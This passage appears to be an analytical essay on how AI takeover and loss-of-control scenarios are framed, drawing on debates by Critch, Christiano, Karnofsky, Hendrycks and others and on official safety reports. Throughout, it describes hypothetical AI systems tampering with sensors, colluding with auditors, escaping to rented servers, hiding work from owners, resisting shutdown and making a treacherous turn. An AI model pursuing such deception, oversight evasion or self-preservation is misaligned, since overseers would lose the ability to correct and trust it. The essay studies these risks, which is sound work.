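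He could think of two answers. The aligned executives might have handed over to unaligned ones, in which case Kosoy was right. Or they might have wanted to help people but had to spend more and more on staying competitive. In that case he did not see why they could not keep accumulating resources while still letting the shareholders decide how to use them.

Critch replied with a more detailed story about the board. At first the automated executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. Then they realise that these meetings slow the company down, and they tell the executive to act without them, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement. Critch regarded this as a failure of bargaining between companies and pointed to antitrust law as one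 obstacle.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two companies each earn 10 if both keep the check-ins. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. If both drop them, each earns 7. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by dropping them (12 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 5), so both end up with 7. Neither executive has disobeyed anyone. But 7 is still a positive payoff, and Christiano asked why the losses would continue until the shareholders had nothing left.

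He did not accept that Critch's executive was aligned. He called a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants a "paradigm example of being misaligned". He also considered a system misaligned if it behaves well only when somebody can check, while understanding that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths.

Critch and Christiano were describing different stages of the story. As long as the directors understand and accept the trade they are making, the executive is doing what they asked. By the time it is using up their oxygen, it is clearly doing something they don't intend. Critch still had to explain how the first stage leads to the second.

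### Alignment by degrees

His explanation was that alignment comes in degrees and can decline gradually. He complained that Christiano treated "aligned" as a yes-or-no property, and he thought it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. He contrasted 1 to the millionth power, which is still 1, with 0.9999 to the millionth power, which is about 4 in 10^44.

If a system gets each decision right with probability 0.9999 and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets a million decisions right in a row is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. On average it makes about 100 errors in those million decisions, and a company would probably be delighted with software that made so few small mistakes. The tiny chance of a perfect run is alarming only if a single mistake is enough to cause disaster and nobody can repair it.

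The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because copies of one model share its flaws and companies copy each other's methods. If errors were instead perfectly correlated, the system would get either every decision right or every decision wrong. The chance of a perfect record would rise from 4 in 10^44 to 9,999 in 10,000. The average number of errors would still be 100, but only because of a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million errors at once. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, so assuming independence overstates the chance of at least one error and understates the chance that nearly everything goes wrong together, which is the greater danger to humanity.

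Critch's number works better as a model of gradual erosion. Suppose a board keeps 99.99% of its remaining influence each time it gives something up. After 10,000 concessions it has 37% of its original influence left, and after a million it has practically none. But if a thorough check-in restored its full influence after every 1,000 concessions, the figure would never drop below 90%. The outcome depends on whether the boards keep checking, which can't be calculated from Critch's number.

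Another commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how hard check-ins are. The commenter reasoned that if a small team can do one in a couple of days, a company that skips a few is only slightly off course. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned from the start. The commenter thought Critch's approach assumes a stable world in which people keep imperfect systems in line through constant vigilance and good institutions, while Christiano would nearly always find it easier to fix the systems.

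### Why would the worst companies win?

Critch feared that entities that care only about acquiring resources would outcompete those that care about anything else. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. In his example, people on average save 99% of their income and he saves only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, his share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is nearer a third, which helps his case. He added that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such an economy, and that taxes already move much more than this from high savers to low savers.

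Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he worried about the early period. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency develops inside one of them and makes it more productive. The other culture feels threatened and lets a similar subculture develop. Each step is too small for the leaders to notice and negotiate over. Eventually the two subcultures cooperate with each other better than their host cultures do, and they overwhelm both.

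Christiano asked why the subcultures would cooperate so well. He argued that if American and Chinese manufacturers made the same product, an American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would weed out the firm that shared. Critch answered that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He said he would try to address the main confusions in a new post, and the exchange ended without agreement on this point.

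Carl Shulman, who had argued with Christiano about robot armies in 2019, doubted that governments would stand by. He noted that the leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn them that they were about to die. He thought a bargain was feasible because few governments are involved. He accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably would not.

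Critch responded by estimating at least a 10% chance that, some time this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until people involuntarily went extinct. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a world takeover by a single power, the catastrophe in the best-known stories. These were his personal estimates, and he said they had come down considerably over the previous three years or so.

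The most promising example of a catastrophe without misaligned AI was another commenter's revision of the war story, in which the AI advisers on both sides honestly believe that threatening automatic retaliation is the best strategy. They explain the threats to their leaders and convince them. But the advisers are bad at bargaining, and once a war starts it moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such a decision to systems so incompetent. He expected an AI that powerful to forecast the risk reasonably well. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see their systems excel at many other things and assume they excel at this too.

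Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his alignment newsletter, thought that the Production Web requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would stop being very plausible if people greatly reduced either one. Critch agreed. That is probably the fairest verdict, and it puts the Production Web between a purely institutional failure and a pure AI failure. Critch conceded that the network as a whole is misaligned with human culture, but maintained that each part could be aligned well enough with the people who deal with it for them to let it keep running. People who test AI systems one at a time might therefore pass every part of such a network.

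### The catastrophe that nobody sees on camera

Neither Kosoy nor Christiano was defending the picture of a single rogue machine. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own story of a slow catastrophe, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he said was similar in many ways. Roughly, "outer" alignment means giving a system a training objective that matches what people want, and "inner" alignment means ensuring that the system really pursues that objective. In this story, inner alignment turns out to be a small problem. The catastrophe happens because the systems faithfully try to make things look good to people.

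At first, AI systems run factories, design drones and choose investments in ways that make sense, and people make a great deal of money. Then the systems' work becomes too complicated to judge directly, so people judge it by results, such as the money in their accounts or the safety of American cities in war games. This leads to some early accidents. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it still look cheerful.

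People fix each of these problems by punishing systems for frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that anyone will ever recognise as a problem. As long as people understand what the cameras might miss, this is nearly the same as avoiding problems. But AI systems go on to design the factories, the regulations and the sensors. Eventually the machinery for detecting problems breaks down, and no report shows it. Machines tamper with sensors, seize data centres and replace the records with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

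Many people notice that something is wrong long before this. They feel they are on a train moving too fast to jump off, though for a time they could still shut everything down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. The harm is also hard to identify, since people have beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

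For a while, AI watchdogs explain what is worth worrying about, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. Sceptical auditors always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms people understand, while other auditors always report that all is well. Engineers who take a factory apart find huge numbers of incomprehensible robots. The final collapse does not surprise experts, because they could only build better sensors by thinking of new ones themselves, and people think too slowly to keep up.

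Both stories have prosperity, baffled regulators and a race that nobody can leave unilaterally. They differ in the alignment of the machines. When a commenter asked which systems in the story were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were, since each looks for plans whose results people will approve of in hindsight. He stressed that none of them were trying to help people and failing because of how they interacted. An honest watchdog would have explained to people how the sensors were likely to fail.

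Christiano did not think his story especially likely. It assumed that alignment was harder than he expected and society more competent, and he placed it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He was sceptical that people would be so unified, and could imagine civilisation collapsing much earlier amid fraud and shouting. One commenter asked why no security system would earn a reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano replied that people would have to be unable to recognise the plan as bad even after someone had pointed out every catch, and said this was one way the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations. Wei Dai asked what would prevent AI-powered propaganda from driving people insane first. Christiano thought the systems would still be aligned enough to screen most people's messages, but Dai doubted that any filter could tell an attack from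 an ordinary argument.

The machines eventually use force, so this catastrophe ends as a takeover. But for most of the story, an investigator looking for an escape or open resistance would find neither, though many people in the story are searching hard.

Christiano described a quieter catastrophe in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. His default picture of failure was that "the world will gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but finds that nothing ever happens and can't tell whom to hold accountable. He thought people could not take the work back because they would have nobody else as efficient to give it to, and because by the time they were sure that things were going badly, the AI systems might already control the means of reassigning it.

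He expected this quiet version because he doubted that people would push back very hard. If they were very unhappy and tried to turn the systems off, he expected something more like violent conflict. So the same misaligned systems could produce a slow drift or an open revolt, depending on how people responded. A system may never have resisted its operators only because none of them tried to stop it, which makes it harder to separate quiet misalignment neatly from the rogue-AI picture.

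### What specialists thought likely

These arguments took place among a few dozen people, so they do not show how common each view was. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* is a better source. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett published this summary of their survey in June 2021, but they had collected the answers in August 2020, before either of the 2021 stories appeared. They wrote to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%).

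The respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate the probability that each of these scenarios was the one that happened:

1. A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
2. Many AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Part II of Christiano's 2019 post.
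3. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in Part I of the same post, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
4. People fight a war that AI has made possible or made worse.
5. People deliberately misuse AI.
6. Something else happens.

The median probability for each of the first five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. For the scenario with a single hostile system, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For each scenario, individual answers differed from the mean by between 9 and 18 percentage points on average. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain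 of a different scenario, the average difference would have been about 28 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Specialists in 2020 therefore did not equate AI risk with one rogue system. 69% said they had lowered their estimate for that scenario since they first worked in the field, although some may have done so only because they now expected another disaster to come first. The broader rogue-AI picture also includes groups of AI systems and covers the first two scenarios. Their mean probabilities were each between 15% and 18%, or about a third together. This sum is rough because respondents skipped any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The median respondent put 50% in total on the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI takes control of the future.

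The survey gives the critics more support on the question of attention. Carlier and colleagues wrote that most discussion in the field was about misaligned systems taking control, and that the single-system scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, even though respondents did not consider it much more likely. Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up. This suggests that specialists' beliefs had spread across a wider range of scenarios than their published work covered. Part of that gap may be delay, since nearly all of the rival scenarios were only about four years old by then.

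The survey's questions were also loose, defining a catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this could include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. Carlier and colleagues confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, admitted that the instructions should have said so, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlap. For example, a respondent could have put the Production Web under easily measured goals or under "something else".

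The blogger Scott Alexander described some of the unpublished results in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents who worked on policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while those who worked on the technology worried somewhat more about technical failures. Alexander was surprised that war and misuse had not ranked well above the more speculative scenarios.

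All of these respondents had already chosen to work on AI safety or governance, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. It also reported that there was still a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

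## 2022–2023: The case for calling it a takeover

By 2021, people explaining AI risk to the public often began by telling them to forget about killer robots. That March, Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast The Weeds and asked whether the danger was real. The journalist Kelsey Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like the film. She thought such stories had damaged work on the subject because robots that hate humanity sound ridiculous. She offered the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

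The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, thought Piper should simply have said yes. The post, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed separately that the film describes the danger accurately, that denying the resemblance loses trust, and that people act on threats they can picture. Carl Shulman had made the first point in 2019, when he objected to wording that hid the robot armies. skluug claimed no expertise. In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful case for the takeover picture.

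### Skynet's motives

The usual complaint about *Terminator* was that its AI, Skynet, hates people. Yudkowsky made this complaint in 2018, saying that everyone in the field was annoyed with journalists who illustrated their articles with the Terminator. He said that nobody serious expected computers to spontaneously develop a wish to do harm.

skluug went back to the dialogue and found no hatred there. In the first film Skynet decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. HAL 9000 turns on the crew in *2001* for a similar reason, because their talk of shutting it down seems to endanger the mission. Omohundro's argument of 2008 has the same logic. Dylan Matthews, whose Vox article had contrasted Christiano's scenarios with the film, admitted in the comments that he had not seen it for a while.

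skluug's own case for AI risk had only two steps: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Both steps fit Skynet, but they also fit Part I of Christiano's 2019 post, in which nobody fires a shot. skluug accepted that other researchers thought other failures more likely, and argued that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views together represented the field fairly well. The 2020 survey of specialists gives that only partial support, since its respondents also took war and deliberate misuse seriously.

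Several commenters made a better objection, that the film teaches people the wrong response. It puts the danger in androids, so a viewer might conclude that AI without a body is safe. It is also mostly about people winning physical fights against machines, whereas one commenter thought humanity would lose at once, without a war. skluug called this the most glaring hole in the post. The reply was that any particular route to world domination is unlikely, and that an army of humanoid robots, though especially unlikely, is at least easy to picture.

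Yglesias gave a neater answer in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published that spring in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He argued that the relevant part of the films happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. He also liked how the series portrays institutions. In the second film the heroine tries to prevent Skynet by destroying one company's research, but in the third we learn that she only delayed it, because rival militaries still want such systems.

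The offscreen part of the plot also includes a handover. The armed forces fit the computers to their bombers, the bombers fly with a perfect record, and people then remove human decisions from strategic defence. They try to switch the system off only after that. A faithful summary would therefore include something like the ministry that delegates its decisions, as well as the machine in revolt. But Yglesias conceded that most viewers remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, so the accuracy defence works less well for what people remember of the film than for the screenplay.

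### Three hundred million workers

An AI revolt is a serious threat only if the AI could win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mostly argued that a vastly superhuman mind would invent weapons and manipulate people in ways nobody could match. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (June 2022), Karnofsky argued that the danger does not depend on such superhuman intelligence. By "defeat" he meant that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not that they could subtly manipulate people. He left the question of why AI systems would want to do this for later.

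He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated how much computing a transformative AI would need. Suppose that around 2036 a company trains a system that can do more or less any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that went into training would then pay for

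10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work by a single copy, which is about 300 million years. The company could use it to run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The result depends on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the model and to run it, so moderate errors in either figure do little to weaken the argument. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the company could still run 30 million. Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival of human-level AI, and said that Cotra's central estimates would give an even larger number of copies. He expected the population to reach billions, because the copies could earn money, rent more machines and look for ways to run more efficiently.

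A reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent 99% of its budget on training and could not afford to run anything. Karnofsky replied that people who had funded a speculative project would pay as much again once it had proved transformative, and that computing would soon get cheaper. Another reader pointed out that a system that keeps learning might keep costing about as much as it did to train. This objection is more serious, because the calculation assumes that running a finished system costs very little compared with training it.

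Even a large number of AI systems could be stopped by unplugging their servers. Karnofsky answered that the systems would need only a modest amount of property that is safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies through money, threats or genuine promises, and have them rent servers in their own names. Or they might take over part of a company's data centre while every report showed them working hard for the company. From there they could buy equipment, develop weapons and infiltrate other systems. He expected people to discover occasional thefts and lies, but he did not expect these discoveries to persuade the world to stop using AI.

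Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the systems would cooperate with each other against people. A commenter objected that even a small difference in goals might bring two powerful optimisers into conflict. Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear answer, but thought that AI systems from similar training processes would probably resemble one another more than they resembled humans. Richard Ngo had found the same gap in Christiano's Part II.

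The other assumption is that people would not react in time. Karnofsky compared the situation to a civil war, where a population can go from quiet to fighting very quickly once it sees a chance of success. The commenter answered that people could also go from quiet to fighting, and that nearly everyone would be on the same side. The security technologist Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, was even more confident that people would react in time. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected somewhat less belligerent machines to come before the really dangerous ones, and grumpy and annoying machines before those. Schneier concluded that people would see any new security risk long before it arrived. Brooks's sequence is reassuring if machines show their dispositions as they acquire them. It is much less reassuring for a treacherous turn, because the systems that misbehave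 early are the ones that plan badly, and their operators will fix them and carry on.

Karnofsky's argument therefore supports the claim that if hundreds of millions of capable AI systems cooperated against humanity, they could plausibly win. It gives no probability that they would try. It also fits the picture of a rogue AI less closely than his title suggests. In his main version, people create the huge AI population themselves and put it to work throughout the economy because doing so is profitable. In his other version, people have kept AI scarce, and a single system breaks out and copies itself onto unused computing power. Preventing the main version would require monitoring how much work people hand over to AI, years before any system resists.

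The argument spread beyond the essay. Wiblin and Harris (2023) headlined a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, with the claim that AI need be no smarter than humans to take over. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, recorded the essay as a course reading.

### What went into the "rogue AIs" class

In June 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) included rogue AIs as one of four categories of risk, sorted by cause. In malicious use, someone intends harm. In an AI race, competition pushes everyone towards it. Organisational risks arise from accidents in organisations, while the danger from rogue AIs comes from inside the AI. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside all worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and wrote for a general audience, with stories and pictures.

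"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) defined rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests", which is close to a definition of misalignment and does not require the AI to escape. The paper divided the category into proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception. Most people would expect the last two, which include the treacherous turn and AI systems that copy themselves to poorly monitored data centres.

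Proxy gaming is what Christiano described in Part I, and the examples are mundane. In one, software that the American healthcare industry used to pick out patients who needed extra care treated past healthcare costs as a sign of how ill a patient was. But the healthcare system spent more on white patients than on black patients with the same needs, so the software gave the same risk score to a white patient and a considerably sicker black one. It picked out fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have. The case involved no concealment, planning or resistance, yet Hendrycks and colleagues put this quiet misalignment under "rogue AIs".

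Hendrycks and colleagues admitted that goal drift is more speculative. People often want money at first for what it buys and later for its own sake. An AI system that learns from rewards might likewise come to value whatever usually accompanies the reward. Drift could also happen to a whole population of AI agents as they imitate each other or as competition favours some goals over others. Goal drift doesn't require an AI to escape either, though Hendrycks and colleagues thought it would be very dangerous in a society that already depended on such agents.

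Hendrycks and colleagues discussed dependence on AI separately, under "AI race". In their scenario, companies replace workers with AI to keep up with rivals, people lose the incentive to learn skills, and eventually nobody understands how civilisation works. They called this enfeeblement and expected it to come "not from a violent coup by AIs, but from a gradual slide into dependence". Humanity, they said, would then no longer be in effective control. They compared the result to *WALL-E*, a film in which machines look after passive humans.

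Both sides of the dispute can use this arrangement. A defender can point out that the class called "rogue" already contains the quiet failures, and that a neighbouring class covers the slow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also thought that an existential catastrophe would most probably come about because rivals could not agree to end their races, rather than because of a rogue machine. A critic can reply that the label does not match the contents, since a reader who remembers the word "rogue" and the story that illustrates it will not think of a hospital's risk scores. In that story, called "Treacherous Turn", an AI passes its safety tests with ease, wins people's trust and secures its hardware against shutdown.

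The match matters most for remedies. For rogue AIs, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an international off-switch, legal liability for cloud providers that host dangerous agents, and technical research. An off-switch would not have helped the patients, because any hospital could already have stopped using the software. They needed someone to compare the scores with their actual health. Some of the proposed research bears on this, such as work on detecting when AI systems exploit a flawed measure. So does the advice to keep AI out of places where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, which would rule out the ministry's delegation.

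Researchers would probably have separated misalignment from human dependence on AI even without the word "rogue". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the label "misalignment risks" instead, but it still groups the gaming of flawed objectives with the treacherous turn and puts enfeeblement under "systemic risks". Anyone who sorts risks by cause will tend to do the same, because people can become dependent on AI that works exactly as they intended.

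### Candour, and who is listening

The argument from candour can hold even if the takeover picture is not the whole truth. skluug suspected that people who rejected the comparison with *Terminator* were reasoning backwards, denying any resemblance because the public thinks the film is silly and they didn't want AI risk to seem silly too. skluug called this dishonest and short-sighted. An expert who says "it's not like that" and then describes machines that exterminate humanity leaves the audience wondering whether they have misunderstood or the expert is hiding something.

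A commenter replied that people often have to communicate an idea before anyone has agreed to discuss it patiently. Busy people decide quickly whether an idea deserves attention, and many machine-learning engineers and policy staff were already sceptical. The worry resembles the film in some ways and differs in others, so a speaker can stress the differences without saying anything false. Linking the worry to a film might also make people suspect that it came from the film. In a follow-up, skluug withdrew the charge of dishonesty as too idealistic and accepted that Piper might just have different priorities.

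I think the surviving version of the argument is about consistency.

It asks only those who privately expect a takeover to say so in public. Someone who thinks Part I is the most likely failure would be evasive if she talked about Skynet to get attention.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have applied the argument to themselves more strictly than anyone else. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scott Alexander described their strategy in his Astral Codex Ten review of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others who worry about AI prefer a moderate tone, which keeps universities, companies and governments willing to talk to them. MIRI is betting that the public is tired of cautious, market-tested language and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case without hedging.

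Neither side of the 2022 exchange could show that its approach earned more trust. One commenter reported that the comparison had made the danger feel more real to the people he talked to. Another proposed testing messages on focus groups, and a third doubted that this would suit fairly smart people who can follow a long argument. The disagreement is partly about who needs persuading. skluug thought AI safety might eventually need large-scale public funding, and therefore a message for ordinary voters, but accepted that public concern about climate change had followed an expert consensus, which AI did not yet have.

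### Do vivid stakes move people?

skluug's best evidence for vividness was about asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord had described how a comet struck Jupiter in the 1990s, how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and how programmes to track asteroids won support from both American parties. But Ord was not optimistic about repeating this with other catastrophic risks. An asteroid film also has the advantage that everybody agrees what an asteroid is and which way it is going.

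Vividness also repels some people. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compared a conference on the threat of advanced AI to a service in somebody else's church, where he kept encountering an "unshakable belief in imagined threats". On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Alex Hanna complained in May 2026 that Bernie Sanders, the US senator, had spent most of an event on doom and mentioned data centres and jobs only in passing. Both are committed sceptics, so their reactions are weak evidence of how undecided people respond. Hanna's complaint also differs from the narrowing argument, because she wanted attention for harms that AI companies are causing now, most of which involve no misalignment.

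Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the most ambitious attempt to make the takeover vivid. Its middle part follows Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable starts by working on a large set of mathematics problems, then escapes and secretly gathers resources. A global pandemic follows, and Sable eventually becomes superintelligent. The book's first part gives the general argument, and the last discusses what to do.

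*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the story "isn't a prediction" and warns readers not to fixate on one narrative, because a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. If a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of going as told, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. The page argues that the outcome can still be easier to predict than the route when many routes lead to the same place. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that the case rests on the arguments in the first part, and invites unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. It says that such stories, in the writers' experience, make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

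They also chose a slow version. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped straight to superintelligence. They thought this was entirely plausible but would have seemed less so to readers. The longer route also let them show how many options an escaped AI would have.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the caveats help. Alexander thought them appropriate for what he called a sci-fi story. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that the book never states its premises clearly. Their title points to a real difficulty, because if the details of Sable's escape don't matter, critics can't refute the book by finding fault with them and have to address the general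 argument instead. A review in Lawfare, which covers law and security, took that approach and found three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Karnofsky's numbers are relevant to the second question, but the story of Sable doesn't settle any of the three.

A later 40-minute video of the story drops several plot points and makes Sable more like existing systems, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, for example, Sable reasons in raw numbers that people cannot read instead of in ordinary language. The page that accompanies the video, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to critiques of the book, including the one by Barnett and his colleagues.

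All these versions include an escape. Yudkowsky and Soares's disclaimers cover the choice of escape route, but critics of the rogue-AI picture ask why the example is an escape at all. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why they picked this setup: "Because it's plausible and easy to write." Ease of writing would favour a story about a machine that escapes over one about a slightly biased pension adviser, whichever was more likely. Wei Dai had worried in 2019 that readers would mistake one vivid story for the main AI risk, and a note on a website will reach far fewer readers than the story does.

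## 2023–2026: What official texts count as loss of control

The narrowing argument's second premise is that the people who write definitions and design tests base them on the image of a machine in revolt. Their texts are public, so anyone can check whether they cover the three invented cases: the agent that copies itself onto rented machines, the pension adviser that favours whatever earns high ratings, and the ministry whose officials can no longer overrule the systems that decide benefit claims.

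### The British paper and the Bletchley Declaration

The earliest of these texts, and one of the broadest, is a discussion paper on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) that the UK government published in October 2023, shortly before it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its section on loss of control begins with people, who "may increasingly hand over control of important decisions to AI systems". The first factor it lists is that people keep handing over decisions and find it harder and harder to take control back. The second is that AI systems "actively seek to increase their own influence". The officials expected the first factor to make the second easier.

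Organisations were already using misaligned systems, the officials wrote, such as recommendation algorithms that lead people to more extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. People keep handing over control because the systems are cheaper than human decision-makers or at least as good, and because people tend to trust automated advice too much. As production comes to depend on AI, restoring human control gets more expensive. Society may then move against its long-term interests even though no developer intended it. The officials compared this to climate change, which many people see happening but struggle to stop.

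The ministry fits this account closely. The adviser fits the beginning of it, as one of the misaligned systems already in use. It also fits the second factor, because the officials listed language models' tendency to respond as though they shared the user's views as an early sign of an ability to manipulate people. They noted that larger models did this more. The paper also covers the escaping agent, but as something no system could yet manage. Gizmodo's article on the paper was about rogue AI and left out the half that concerns people.

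Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The summit held a roundtable on "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", according to the chairs' summaries (UK government, 2023), but the declaration does not use the phrase. It refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which it lists beside deliberate misuse. This wording fits the adviser, whose slant nobody intended, better than the ministry, whose officials intended every step of the delegation. The declaration comes closest to the ministry's case when it mentions "appropriate human oversight", one entry in a long list of things that need attention.

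### Active and passive loss of control

As host of the summit, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science for the participating countries. In the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. They distinguished two kinds of loss of control. In active loss of control, the AI works against human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The passive kind is based partly on research into automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues added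 that competing companies and governments may delegate more than they would otherwise choose to.

The ministry example is almost a textbook case of passive loss of control, so defenders who say that the phrase includes slow handovers can cite a government-commissioned report. But the passage is short, and Bengio and colleagues devoted most of the rest of the chapter to active loss of control, remarking that researchers had given most attention to the active kind that nobody designed or ordered. Their table of ten relevant capabilities lists things a model can do, such as deception, autonomous replication and offensive hacking, and doesn't cover how dependent people have become. They returned briefly to the passive kind near the end, where they remarked that researchers had sketched only in broad terms how either kind could lead to a catastrophe, and that the passive kind had had "particularly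 limited study".

This differs from what the critics describe, because Bengio and colleagues named the passive kind, drew it in a diagram and explained why they were moving on. A review tends to give each topic about as much space as existing research does, whatever its writers think loss of control means. The practical effect may still be similar, because an official who turns to the chapter for evidence will find almost all of it concerns the active kind.

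The adviser belongs to neither kind. It is misaligned by the 2025 report's definition, and Bengio and colleagues said that existing systems often are to some degree. They also described an experiment in which the adviser's mechanism appeared. When people judged an AI system's summaries under time pressure, the system learned to write increasingly convincing but false summaries, some with invented quotations that the judges took for real. In the chapter, however, they presented this result as a clue to how future systems might come to undermine control. The adviser's slant doesn't itself count as loss of control, because that requires a system outside anyone's control with no clear path back, and the adviser's operators could retrain or withdraw it as soon as somebody measured the slant.

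The same requirement excludes some escapes. If the developer finds and deletes the runaway copy within an hour, there was a clear path back. But Bengio and colleagues did not require a catastrophe. They gave the example of computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the definition so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Read on its own, the new wording fits the ministry's case better than the old one did. The minister can still regain control by switching the systems off, but that would stop benefit payments.

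A footnote then excludes the ministry by confining the section to active loss of control. It says that a later section, on human autonomy, partly discusses scenarios similar to the passive kind. Passive loss of control had a paragraph and a branch of a diagram in 2025 but only a footnote in 2026. The 2026 text also names three conditions for loss of control: an AI system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them in ways that undermine control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The ministry easily meets the third condition, since its systems do critical work and have permission to act, but those systems need not have any harmful propensity. The text also excludes the adviser, because it separates loss of control from the unintended behaviour of current systems, which it treats as a matter of reliability. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*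 welcomes the 2026 definition for being this narrow.

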